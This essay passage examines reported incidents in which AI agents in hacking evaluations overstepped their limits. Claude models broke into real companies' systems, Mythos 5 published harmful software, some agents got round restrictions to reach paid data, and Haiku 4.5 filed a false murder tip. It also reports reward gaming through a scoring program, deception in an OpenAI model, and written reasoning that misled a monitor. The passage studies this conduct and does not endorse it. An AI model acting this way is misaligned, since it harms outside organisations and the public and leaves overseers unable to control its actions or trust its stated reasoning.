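### Anthropic's incidents

Nine days after OpenAI first disclosed its incident, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had also entered real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a longer analysis.

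Each exercise asked the model to retrieve secret information from a fictional company. None of the prompts specified which systems the model could attack, so unclear instructions are a better explanation here than in OpenAI's case. This explanation fits Claude Opus 4.7 best. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target and the model could reach it. When Anthropic's researchers replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often.

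Claude Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to excuse. It published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Throughout the run, the model mostly wrote that the internet it had reached was a simulation. Researchers replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the software, adding evidence that the target was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before. It reliably abandoned the original plan only when told outright in a message that the target was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

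Anthropic calls this recklessness and found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task. Too much zeal for the task would explain the behaviour well, because the model was still trying to get the information its prompt had asked for. Pursuit of reward would also explain it, since the model would pass by finding that information. OpenAI's incident better distinguishes the two explanations, because many of the agents had given up on a real solution but kept trying to get the score.

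The replays also suggest a simpler influence, which is how recently the model was reminded of its limits. When researchers added a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays. When three of the model's own steps came between the reminder and the harmful action, it stopped in only 40%. This resembles the drift seen in controlled tests, and may likewise be a habit rather than a sign of a lasting goal.

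The two other models did try to stop. An unreleased research model ended its attack when it realised that the target was real, although it carried on in most of the replays. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abandon its task and could not. Anthropic has not yet studied that incident in the same depth. If an agent has no way to quit, its persistence is poor evidence that it wanted to continue.

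### Working around restrictions

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described a wider range of behaviour, most of it less serious. In most cases, a model worked around a restriction when it could have stopped. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that some models got round restrictions to reach paid data. Unclear instructions don't easily explain this, since the restriction showed that the data wasn't free. Zeal and the pursuit of reward are both plausible explanations, because either would give a model a reason to get the data.

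Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports a different kind of failure. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it filled in a police form with an invented account of seeing someone in the area. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but Anthropic, quoted by Bot Mutiny, said they "did not rule out form submissions".

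Unclear instructions explain the model's false tip to the police about a murder better than any goal does. The model was doing the sort of thing it had been asked to do, and there is no sign that it had any further use for the tip. But unclear instructions are not a full explanation, because nobody should need a specific rule against giving the police false information about a murder. The model still failed to do what people meant, though an AI can fail in that way without wanting anything different.

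In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

Trouble staying within a task is compatible with all four readings. Unclear instructions are a weaker explanation for deception, because a model that has misunderstood its instructions has nothing to hide. The deception could still serve an assigned goal, a high score or a goal of the model's own, and the reported findings do not show which. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If that model met the standards its predecessor had failed, such trouble does not always increase with skill.

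### When an agent's reasoning misleads

Much of the evidence about these agents' goals comes from the reasoning they wrote as they worked. In July, Anthropic relied on that reasoning when it said that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' stated beliefs.

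In one experiment, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions, one at a time and without the rest of the run. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated a result as a sign of the real internet after only about 1% of its actions. The model also acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when researchers described its answer as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise.

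These results show that an agent's written reasoning can be a poor record of what it could have recognised. The same written reasoning from Mythos 5 also led one of Anthropic's automatic monitors to conclude that the environment was simulated, so that monitor would have missed the incident. The results do not establish a hidden goal. A model that had reasoned its way into a convenient mistake might behave the same way, and Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading.

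Wijk and colleagues had too much text to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose work it was reading, and the researchers could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Their finding that agents rarely tried to hide from humans is therefore less certain than their finding about the scoring program, which the agents' messages and actions also support.

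### How often do agents stop?

Neither company's account of its incidents says how often agents stop when they could get round a restriction, so we can't judge from them whether agents usually keep to what they were told.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. If there were 20,000, the roughly 700 that joined the attack would be 3.5% of the total, so the behaviour looks rare. But it looks normal among the agents already using the message system, over 90% of which joined. The rest might have solved their tasks, given up, or never found the messages. Wijk and colleagues can't tell us which, because they studied agents that had found the messages.

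Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious as the four it reported, which involved seven runs. The search doesn't show how often agents behave well, since many of them may have had no internet access or no reason to break a rule. Anthropic's case studies describe models that acted on their own motivation against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model. These are the closest cases to a model having a goal of its own, but Anthropic chose them to make abstract threats concrete, so they don't show how common such behaviour is or whether the same model would protect other models whatever its task.

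The hacking tests also ran with reduced safeguards. When OpenAI later repeated its test with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to break into computer systems fell by as much as a factor of 100 or more. This suggests that ordinary users would see far less of the behaviour. To the extent that the new instructions caused the drop, it is also evidence against the models having a stubborn goal of their own. But the problem can occur without a faulty test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

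The closest thing to a rate comes from a simulation in which Anthropic tried to recreate its own incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has some evidence that additional alignment training reduced the biased reasoning behind such actions. The newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their environment was simulated. Since it was, the 30% may not carry over to real systems, but Mythos 5 had written much the same thing about an environment that was real.
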